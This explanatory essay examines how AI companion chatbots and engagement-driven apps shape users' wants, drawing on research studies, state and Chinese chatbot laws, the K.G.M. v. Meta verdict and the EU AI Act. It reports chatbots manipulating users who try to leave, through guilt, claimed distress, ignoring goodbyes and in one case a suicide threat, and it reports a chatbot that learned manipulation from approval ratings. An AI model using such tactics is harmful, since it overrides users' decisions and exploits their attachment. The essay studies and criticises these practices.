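Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. A man who moves to a town where he knows nobody may talk to one every evening and eventually say he prefers it to people. This could be sour grapes, if he stopped wanting friends because he saw no way of making any. But the company usually earns more the longer he talks, so it has a reason to keep him using the app, and its efforts to do so may also have shaped his preference.

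*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which examines young adults' romances with AI companions, suggests how a user could come to resemble the fox. A companion is always available and attends mainly to the user's needs, so the friction and compromise of human relationships may start to feel less worthwhile. But someone with plenty of friends might feel the same way after a few months with a companion. That would not be adaptation, because a lack of options would not explain the change.

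### What happens when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user tries to leave. Across three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a goodbye, and the share was higher in longer conversations. Makers of companion apps therefore often get a warning that a user is about to leave, which makers of ordinary apps seldom get.

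The researchers audited six of the most popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Character.ai, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then say goodbye. The chatbots responded to 37% of the 1,200 farewells with at least one of six tactics. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gives examples.

| Tactic | Example |
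|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" |
| Offering a reason to stay | A selfie the chatbot claims to have taken that day |
| Claiming to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
| Pressing the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation |
| Implying that the user needs permission | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm |

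Five of the six apps used these tactics. The researchers had predicted that Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would not.

The audit doesn't show where the replies came from. Staff may have asked for them, tuning for longer conversations may have selected them, or a model may have learned them from clinging lovers in fiction. Most of the tactics are also quite open. The user can see what the chatbot is trying to make him feel, so they resemble the mother's guilt trip at Christmas more than the hidden frames in the cinema.

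In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is probably so large because people who get an ordinary goodbye soon stop writing. The tactics worked on a general population after only five minutes of chat, so they don't depend on loneliness or a long attachment. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In the final experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive.

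These experiments show that an app can delay someone's exit, but not that it can make anyone want a companion more. The participants' anger suggests that the tactics may make people want one less.

People attached to a companion may react differently. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common such behavior is, and the researchers approached some participants because they had posted about their experiences online.

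De Freitas (2026) suggests why such appeals might hold attached users in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, and they also feel moved to comfort anyone who seems distressed. A user who leaves a pleading companion therefore loses a source of comfort and feels that they are abandoning someone in need. De Freitas predicts that the tactics will work better on more attached users, but researchers have yet to test this.

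### Wanting more and liking less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner can make people want its company. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

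The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and had them talk for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later for a final survey. Some participants talked about emotional and personal topics and others about government policy.

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it). The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other, as when a gambler keeps betting long after it has stopped being fun.

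After the first conversation in the four-week trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, only about three points in total, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19 per session. The rise therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the relationship-avoiding ones.

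Signs of wanting grew. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Their sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions. The warm versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship. Yet four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

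A want that grows while enjoyment doesn't is evidence that something has cultivated it. Someone who learns to appreciate opera usually wants more of it because she enjoys it more. If she enjoyed it less and less and got no other benefit, its merits would explain less of her wish to go, and we would look for another cause. Because the chatbot users were assigned to versions at random, the groups should have been about equally lonely at the start, with similar access to other people. A shortage of human company therefore can't explain why those with the warm versions came to want more than the others did, and the difference came from how the software talked to them.

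One could object that attachment also deepens in a good marriage after the early excitement has gone. Kirk and colleagues reply that participants' sense of being understood and connected declined too, by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions, which makes the comparison doubtful. A better objection is that sadness also rose among people with the cold versions, mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. Some of that sadness may have been regret at the end of a routine. The extra sadness with the warm versions still needs explaining, but the effect was modest.

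Moderately warm versions got the best ratings, so a developer who trained on users' approval of single conversations would probably produce them. The ratings would overstate how much people would enjoy that warmth a month later, and they wouldn't measure how much people had come to want it.

### Loneliness before and after

Some of the evidence favours companions. De Freitas's review describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't accumulate. In another study, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students without it, and felt more connected to their university. In a separate survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves. These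 are users' own reports, but the app has millions of users, so even a small share of them is a strong reason for caution about taking it away.

Other trials found less benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or word games. After 21 days, Replika had made no significant overall difference to their social health or relationships. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. Some texted another student every day, some talked to a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, although the chatbot improved people's mood. De Freitas points out that the paired students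 had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led to longer conversations. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

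*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, has the same problem. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who remained heavily engaged had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. The researchers interpret this as the chatbot displacing human contact. But they measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so the figures could look much the same if users had lost touch with their friends first and then turned to the app.

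Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company, as one would expect if they were adapting to a lack of options. More use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not predict lower social connection on a broader and more stable measure. The researchers call their analysis exploratory. If both effects are real, an app could gradually reduce the human company available to its users and so help create the circumstances they then adapt to.

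### Two changes for the same user

Suppose the man in the new town talks to his companion for two hours every evening, and when a researcher asks how strongly he prefers its company to people's, he answers eight out of ten. That answer fits both diagnoses. We can tell them apart by comparing two possible versions of his next three months, both starting from the same evening.

In the first version, the company removes the retention tactics. The companion keeps its name, memory and warmth, but when he says goodnight it wishes him goodnight and stops. He still knows nobody in town. If his preference drops to four, the tactics were sustaining much of it. If it stays at eight but his evenings with the app shrink to 80 minutes, the tactics were taking up his time but had little effect on what he wanted. Removing them would still be worthwhile, because he gets back 40 minutes he had been trying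 to reclaim.

In the second version, the app stays the same, but a neighbour invites him to a weekly supper and two of the guests start texting him between suppers. If his preference now weakens, it probably depended on his having no one else, just as the fox's opinion of the grapes depended on whether he could reach them.

| Tactics removed | Human company made available | Likely source of the want |
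|---|---|---|
| Preference falls | Preference stays | The app's tactics |
| Preference stays | Preference falls | His lack of human company |
| Preference falls | Preference falls | Both |
| Preference stays | Preference stays | Something else, or both causes blocking each other |

The last row needs a third version, in which both changes happen together. The companion's pleading might keep him at home on supper nights, so offering him company would make no difference by itself. Removing only the pleading might also do nothing if he still has nowhere to go. If his preference falls only when both changes happen, either cause alone was enough to sustain it. If it survives both changes, he may have learned from experience that he likes the companion, though a long habit can also outlast its cause.

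The test is hard to run because removing the farewell tactics leaves the companion's warmth, which can cultivate a want by itself, as Kirk and colleagues found. The company could also make the companion less warm, but warmth is part of what he values, and he might want the companion less simply because he enjoyed it less. Measuring his enjoyment separately would help. If he enjoyed the less warm companion just as much but missed it less between conversations, the warmth had been strengthening his want without adding to his enjoyment.

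The human company also has to be good enough to be a real option, and it has to last beyond a single meeting. In the UBC trial, the students who texted another person were the most likely to keep going after the study ended, which is somewhat encouraging. But they were surrounded by potential friends and hadn't already come to prefer a chatbot. None of these studies made both changes for people who already preferred a chatbot, so we don't know how many companion users belong in each row.

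### Is it insulting to doubt these wants?

A woman who loves her AI companion may find this inquiry offensive. Nobody asks a husband to prove that his attachment would survive a wider choice of partners. Researchers who treat her want as a symptom seem to claim they understand her feelings better than she does, and their conclusions could help justify taking the companion away for her own good. Replika users in one study that De Freitas describes felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Whether such relationships are genuine remains contested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It would be arrogant to settle the question by diagnosing the people in them.

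Much of this objection is right. An adaptive want can be worth satisfying, as Bruckner and Terlazzo argue, and Enoch's warning against taking away someone's best available option applies to a lonely person's companion. Under the two-way test, she keeps the companion, gets more options or a less insistent app, and then chooses for herself. If she still prefers her companion, its critics lose their main reason to doubt that the preference is her own.

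The charge of paternalism is much weaker against a ban on retention tactics. A user who says goodbye has already decided to leave, and retention tactics interfere with that decision. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether an AI companion should serve its user's immediate preferences or challenge them for her long-term benefit. Challenging them could well be paternalistic, but it isn't paternalistic to let her leave when she says she is leaving.

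Some adults may enjoy a companion that begs them to stay, perhaps as part of a romance they have chosen to act out. A company could make a plain goodbye the default and let these users turn on the begging in the settings, when they aren't trying to leave.

### What the rules for companion chatbots address

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). *California SB 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users in danger to crisis services. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

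These are sensible precautions, but they do little about either cause of the want. The man in the new town knows that his companion is software and may still feel guilty about leaving it. The break reminders counter retention, but only weakly and only for minors. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have gone further by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that California's law lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement techniques that those two states have adopted.

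New York's law, in effect since November 5, 2025, similarly requires regular reminders that the companion is an AI and referrals to crisis services, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. The law protects people from confusion and acute danger, but it doesn't stop an app from pleading with them.

China regulates retention tactics directly. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, a national rule in force since July 15, 2026 forbids providers to induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or use emotional manipulation to push people into decisions against their own interests. These bans apply to adults as well as children. Providers must also remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and warn those who seem too dependent. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. The Carnegie Endowment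 (2026) described an earlier draft that required emotional companionship services to end a conversation as soon as the user asked, which would rule out most of the farewell tactics.

The ban on damaging real relationships also protects people's options, because it covers apps that draw users away from their friends. It doesn't help people who had no friends to begin with, and the rule may already have made some people lonelier. In response to it, China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the personas that users had built, with ten days' notice. Some users mourned companions modelled on dead relatives or partners. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, redirected its users to Maoxiang, its app specializing in persona chat. The rule had not required companies to abolish every persona, and they could have removed the manipulative behaviour while keeping the companions.

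Washington's law comes closest to banning the tactics in the audit, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* explains that the law will prohibit a chatbot from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor tries to end a conversation. It will also forbid promoting isolation from family or friends, so it addresses retention and gives some protection to young people's options for human company, but it won't give adults these protections.

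California acted again on September 10, 2026, when its governor signed Adam's Law. Operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The same package of bills limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Session limits restrict retention, but they don't give lonely teenagers anyone else to talk to.

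None of these laws provides human company, and it would be odd to expect chatbot makers to provide it. That job falls to families, neighbours, schools and local governments, and it need not be expensive. In the UBC study, pairing students with strangers on a free messaging app reduced the students' loneliness.

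## The social media addiction trials

Washington's law will forbid chatbots from pleading with minors who try to leave. Most features that keep people on an app break no such rule, so people who think a feature has harmed them have to sue. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), social media companies face thousands of American lawsuits from individuals, school districts and governments, who accuse them of knowingly trying to addict children. Judges and juries in these cases have to decide who is responsible for a child's want when a company chose the app's design without choosing what any particular child would come to crave.

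### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

A young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. brought the first of these cases to reach a jury. Madhyamam's *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user* reports her testimony that she was hooked on YouTube at six and on Meta's Instagram at nine. By 13, she said, she was harming herself and had depression, social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder, an obsessive worry about supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants.

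K.G.M. claimed at trial that the companies negligently designed or ran their platforms and negligently failed to warn of the dangers. The features at issue included infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so the page never ends, and autoplay, which starts another video unless the user stops it. Both remove a moment when she would otherwise have had to decide whether to go on.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) sent the case to trial in November 2025. She noted in her order that neither K.G.M. nor her mother ever saw a warning about Instagram's safety. The mother learned of the dangers from a television programme, long after her daughter had started using the apps, and testified that she would never have given her a phone had she known. Meta argued that warnings would not have helped, because K.G.M. hadn't read Instagram's terms of service. K.G.M.'s expert answered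 that a warning should be large and prominent. Warnings didn't help users of the slanted writing assistant, but a warning to a parent could help, because a parent can act before the child acquires the want.

The jury reached its verdict on 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation. It found both companies negligent and found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. (Fortune, 2026). Ten jurors sided with her on every question about negligence and failure to warn, and two sided with the companies (Good Morning America, 2026). Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports the damages.

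| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Google | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |

In June, Kuhl denied the companies a new trial. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube also appealed, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

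Only one jury in Los Angeles has decided such a case. The next two teenagers the court chose for trial settled or dropped their claims. Another two, who blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for habits that began when they were small children, reached jury selection in October. Snap was the last company to settle with them, on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). A settlement pays the plaintiff but does not establish who was at fault.

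### Fault without an intent to addict

Lawyers grade fault largely by what the person at fault had in mind. Here is how those grades apply to a company whose app makes some users compulsive.

| Ground of liability | What the plaintiff has to show |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The company wanted users to become compulsive |
| Knowledge | It was practically certain that some would, whether or not it wanted this |
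| Recklessness | It saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway |
| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable company would have, even if it never noticed the risk |
| Defective product | The product was unsafe, however careful the company had been |

K.G.M. sued for negligence, so she could win compensation without proving that anyone meant to addict her. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that, each year, switching autoplay off for children would cost a company 50 cents per child, and leaving it on would give one child in 10,000 an illness that does $20,000 worth of damage. The expected harm is $2 per child, so leaving autoplay on is negligent, whatever the company intended. Nobody has reliable figures for this calculation, but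 jurors make a rougher version of the comparison when they decide what a reasonably careful company would have done.

Punitive damages required further proof, such as proof of malice, which in California includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. That kind of malice is close to recklessness, and the jury found it. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a release from K.G.M.'s lawyers, quotes Kuhl's June ruling that Meta ran Instagram with "willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users". Kuhl also found substantial evidence that YouTube had put its profits ahead of concerns about children's safety. A company can act this way without wanting any child to become addicted.

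A company's own records are usually the best evidence of what it knew. The privacy group EPIC writes that a separate lawsuit by the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, which showed that the company understood the risks its designs posed to minors. Companies may stop doing such research to avoid creating evidence against themselves, although a jury can also find a company negligent for never having studied the risks.

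Neither of K.G.M.'s claims required jurors to decide whether Instagram was a defective product. New Mexico used another theory against Meta. Its attorney general accused the company of failing to tell consumers what it knew about addiction and other harms, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, which equals 75,000 violations at the state's maximum fine of $5,000. A disclosure claim concerns what a company told the public, so the state didn't have to prove that Instagram made a particular child ill. But on that theory alone, Meta could keep the same design as long as it was honest about it.

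### Section 230 and the turn to design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If K.G.M. had sued over pictures that made her dislike her body, Meta would have had a strong defence. Her lawyers therefore had to blame features that could have harmed her regardless of what the posts contained.

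Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to content, so her real complaint was about the content. Kuhl rejected this argument in her 2025 order. A feature can be harmful in itself even if it works by keeping someone looking at content, and courts have refused to grant immunity merely because the claim would not exist without other people's posts. Similarly, a museum visitor who falls down a staircase with no handrail would not have been there without the paintings, but the museum is still responsible for the staircase. The comparison favors K.G.M. too much in one respect, because paintings don't injure anyone and some of the posts may have. Kuhl left Meta free to argue to the jury that they had.

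Meta also argued that the First Amendment protects its arrangement of posts as a form of speech. Kuhl answered that endless scrolling is unlike a publisher's choice of what to include in a collection, because it affects how people use the platform whatever they see there. In June she wrote that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Meta calls the whole theory an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment, and expects to win on appeal.

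Even if K.G.M.'s verdict stands, it may not apply to much of what optimizers do. Engineers built infinite scroll deliberately, and it works the same way for everybody. Choosing a post for one girl because she is likely to linger over it is closer to publishing, so a lawsuit over that choice is more likely to face a Section 230 defense. Kuhl ruled in 2024 that some features could not be a basis for liability. When Google asked her to rule out claims about YouTube's curated feeds, she declined on procedural grounds, because a California judge can't use that kind of motion to dispose of only part of a claim. Plaintiffs can therefore challenge autoplay more easily under American law than the "watch next" list that determines what will play.

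### What caused the harm

Meta's main factual defence was that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Kuhl agreed that the causes were complex and left them to the jury. But in California, a substantial factor is one that contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way, even if it wasn't the only cause.

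It is still hard to show that a feature harmed a particular person. Suppose that 15 in every 100 girls would become depressed without infinite scroll, and 20 in every 100 do with it. The feature accounts for five of the 20 cases. If we know nothing else about a depressed girl who used it, there is a one-in-four chance that she would have been well without it. Civil juries decide what is more likely than not, so these figures alone wouldn't win her case, even though the company would have made five in every 100 girls depressed.

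K.G.M. needed evidence about herself. She testified that autoplay and infinite scroll had harmed her, and an expert witness concluded that such features can cause harms like hers. The jury was entitled to believe them, but their testimony is much weaker evidence of causation than the random assignment that let researchers measure the effects of X's feed. Ten jurors thought the features had harmed one young woman, and their verdict is little evidence of how often feeds harm people this way.

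Meta also pointed to her testimony that she used Instagram because she liked what she saw there. Kuhl replied that why she started might be relevant, but there was also evidence about the features that affected her continued use. Colburn's definition of a covert explanation needed the same distinction between what starts a want and what sustains it. For example, a girl may join Instagram to see her friends' pictures but keep scrolling until midnight because the feed has no end.

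She was unlike the fox, at least in the beginning, since she didn't take to Instagram for lack of a better option. She also testified that her relationships at home and at school were strained. If this left her with less company, she could have formed an adaptive preference for the apps on top of the habit.

### Does an optimizer leave a responsibility gap?

Infinite scroll is an easy case because people designed it. Suppose instead that a company lets software choose when to send notifications and tunes it to increase the time people spend on the app. The software learns to send them at 2 a.m. to girls who have just quarrelled with a friend. No engineer thought of this, and the code contains no rule about quarrels.

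In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. The makers of a machine that keeps learning can't fully predict or control it, so it would be unfair to blame them for what it learns. We can't sensibly blame the machine either. On this argument, if such a machine caused a girl to lose months of sleep, nobody would be responsible for the harm.

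The argument asks for too much foresight. A town that never salts its roads can't predict which car will skid, but it can still be responsible for the crash. The engineers could not have predicted the message about the quarrel, but they could have predicted that software allowed to message children at any hour would sometimes wake them if that increased their time on the app. People chose minutes of use as the objective, set no limit on the hours, measured time on the app but not sleep, and kept the system running after the results came in. These are ordinary human decisions, and the last is often the hardest to excuse, because by then the company has data on what its software does.

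This reply doesn't cover every case. A company might search carefully for harmful effects and miss one that no reasonable search would have found. Nobody would then be at fault, just as nobody may be at fault for a drug's side effect too rare to appear in any trial. Product liability law could still make the company compensate the girl, on the grounds that it profits from the software and can spread the cost, even though she would have no one to blame.

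When work is divided among many people in a large company, courts can hold the company itself liable, as the jury did with Meta and Google. The philosopher John Danaher has pointed out that people who have been hurt often want to see a culprit punished, and a payment by a corporation may not satisfy them. Learning software makes this problem more common, but it has existed as long as corporations have. When a company tunes software on its own users and keeps the records, the usual obstacle to holding it responsible is obtaining those records.

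### What users answer for

The jury held Meta responsible for 70% of the compensation and Google for 30%, leaving no share of the responsibility to K.G.M. or her mother. That seems right for habits that began when K.G.M. was six and nine, but how to divide responsibility is less obvious when the user is an adult.

Suppose a 35-year-old man, after years on the same apps, glances at his feed while driving and hits a cyclist. He is to blame even if infinite scroll gave him the habit, because he knew he had it and could have put the phone in the back of the car. The company may also be to blame, but that doesn't reduce his blame. A jury that divides damages between them, however, has to make the shares add up to 100%.

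How far a shaped want excuses someone depends partly on how hard it is to resist. If Parfit's addict ran out of supplies and broke into a pharmacy while in severe pain, we would make some allowance for him. The driver, who was only bored, has less of an excuse. It also depends on whether the person knew enough to take precautions, since a user who doesn't know that an app is training her habits can't plan around them.

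When a user harms only herself, "she kept opening the app" is a poor defence for the company, because it tuned the app to get her to open it. Enoch's argument about consent also applies here if the company wrongfully produced her willingness. She is not helpless, though. She may be the only person who can change how she spends her evenings, and we can tell her so without blaming her for how she came to spend them that way.

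### What money and ordered changes can repair

K.G.M.'s damages can pay for treatment, and the verdict is a public acknowledgment that what happened was not simply her own weakness. But the money does not itself change what she wants. Compensation is also supposed to put people where they would have been without the wrong, and nobody knows what she would have wanted at 20 if she had not grown up on these apps. The simulated recommenders lacked the same baseline.

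One verdict is a tiny deterrent. Newsday (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the company took in its $4.2 million share in about 11 minutes. The threat is that more verdicts like it will follow. If each of the roughly 1,600 people with similar cases in California won $6 million, the defendants would owe $9.6 billion in total.

The states got more money, along with design changes. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a deal announced on 26 August, a week into a federal trial. The court entered the judgment the same day, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, which works out to less than 1% of its 2025 revenue per year. EPIC notes that about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making payments of their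 own. Florida stayed out of the deal, and the Free Speech Center quotes its attorney general calling the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm.

For users under 18, Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day and block its apps from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. By default, it must hold back notifications at night and during school hours. It may not show these users how many likes a post has, and it must offer them a non-personalized feed. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

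The notification rule would stop the 2 a.m. message whether or not anyone at the company knew about it, which is the advantage of limiting what software may do. But these terms don't change what the ranking is optimized for, so Meta could still tune it to make teenagers want more during the two hours they have. The unpersonalized feed restores an option, but teenagers have to choose it, and the experiment on X suggests that those who do will still be following accounts the algorithm found for them. The auditor may be more useful than either measure if the job includes measuring how the ranking affects users, because Meta could hardly claim ignorance of those effects once the attorneys general had a report on them.

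Meta (2026) says the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. It has a commercial reason to want its rivals under the same limits, but it is right that a teenager can open another app at midnight. If the other companies agree to similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

All these limits end at 18, so they don't help K.G.M. or other adults who formed the habit as children. An adult who wants to scroll less would need some of the same protections, such as a feed that stops and a time limit she can set in the morning and can't undo at night. Meta could offer these without a court order, but it would lose some of the time that people spend on its apps and wish they didn't.

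## Europe's ban on manipulative AI

K.G.M. could sue only after two apps had harmed her. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids some manipulative software before it hurts anyone, and it protects adults as well as children. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban.

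### The conditions of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) forbids anyone to sell, launch or use an AI system that meets all of the conditions below. A system that fails to meet any one of them is lawful under this article, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

| Condition | Wording of the Act | What a regulator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | The system uses at least one of the three |
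| Distortion | "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people | People behave differently, or someone aimed at that |
| Impairment | "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | People were less able to judge what they were choosing |
| Changed decision | a decision "they would not have otherwise taken" | Without the technique, they would have chosen differently |
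| Harm | "significant harm" | The decision harmed someone, or was reasonably likely to |

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the guidelines give images or text flashed too quickly for viewers to notice during a video as an example of a subliminal technique. The cinema manager's hidden frames would fit that description, but they would not break the ban, because an ordinary projector is not an AI system and buying an unwanted ice cream is not significant harm. A separate EU law on television and video services bans subliminal advertising even if it causes no harm.

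Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's ban on manipulative AI also covers people who know that a technique is subliminal but cannot resist it. A company therefore can't make such a technique lawful just by telling people about it.

Legislators took the wording about distorted behaviour and informed decisions from the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. That wording is easier to apply to a shop that lies about a discount than to a taste that took a year to form, because the shop's customer makes a single decision and would have decided differently if she had known the truth.

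Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time. The more conditions a regulator must prove, the easier it is for a company to defend itself. If a regulator had an independent 70% chance of proving each of the five conditions, it would win only about 17% of its cases (0.7⁵). Its real success rate would be higher, because evidence for one condition often supports another.

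### Can a provider that aimed at nothing break the ban?

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, banned only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. Critics called it unclear and too weak, and the European Parliament proposed a broader version in 2023. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) reproduces a draft from that April, which already contained both "purposefully manipulative" and "the effect of". The final Act kept both phrases, although the first suggests that someone must intend to manipulate people and the second suggests that the result is enough.

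Part of the conflict disappears because "purposefully" describes the technique, while "objective, or the effect" describes the distortion. ("Objective" here means an aim, not the score that an optimizer raises.) A company that deliberately has its sales chatbot pressure customers with a fake deadline can't defend itself by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's decision.

This doesn't help with software that learned its technique in training. The guidelines therefore also count a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, or "objectively" aims to. They list two ways a system may learn manipulative techniques: from its training data, or because manipulation earned it good ratings from people. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval learned them the second way. On this interpretation,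 purpose is close to Klenk's idea of function, and no person needs to have intended the manipulation.

The guidelines also describe a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some of them into dangerous amounts of exercise, provided that they could reasonably be expected to follow its advice. The provider need not have intended any of this. The Act's preamble excuses the provider if the distortion was caused by factors outside the system that it could not reasonably foresee or control. The standard therefore looks more like negligence than like Baron's combination of an aim and recklessness.

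Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the guidelines differently, reporting that either the provider or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must intend to cause significant harm. But under recital 29, in the preamble, no such intention is necessary as long as the harm results from the manipulation. A recital can't override an article, but it is better evidence of what the legislators meant than a summary of non-binding guidelines, and it is consistent with the words "or the effect". A company's lawyers could still argue that "purposefully" requires a person's purpose, which would exclude more systems from the ban than the Commission's interpretation does.

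If the Commission is right, the ban would probably cover a real chatbot that behaved as the simulated one did with the pharmacist. A woman who sold her pharmacy's medicine to buy lottery tickets could lose her livelihood, and nobody at the company would need to have intended that harm.

### Persuasion that the ban leaves alone

The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists personalised advertising among the main topics. Such advertising is not manipulative in itself, but it becomes so if it uses a banned technique, for example by exploiting a person's anxieties to sell something harmful.

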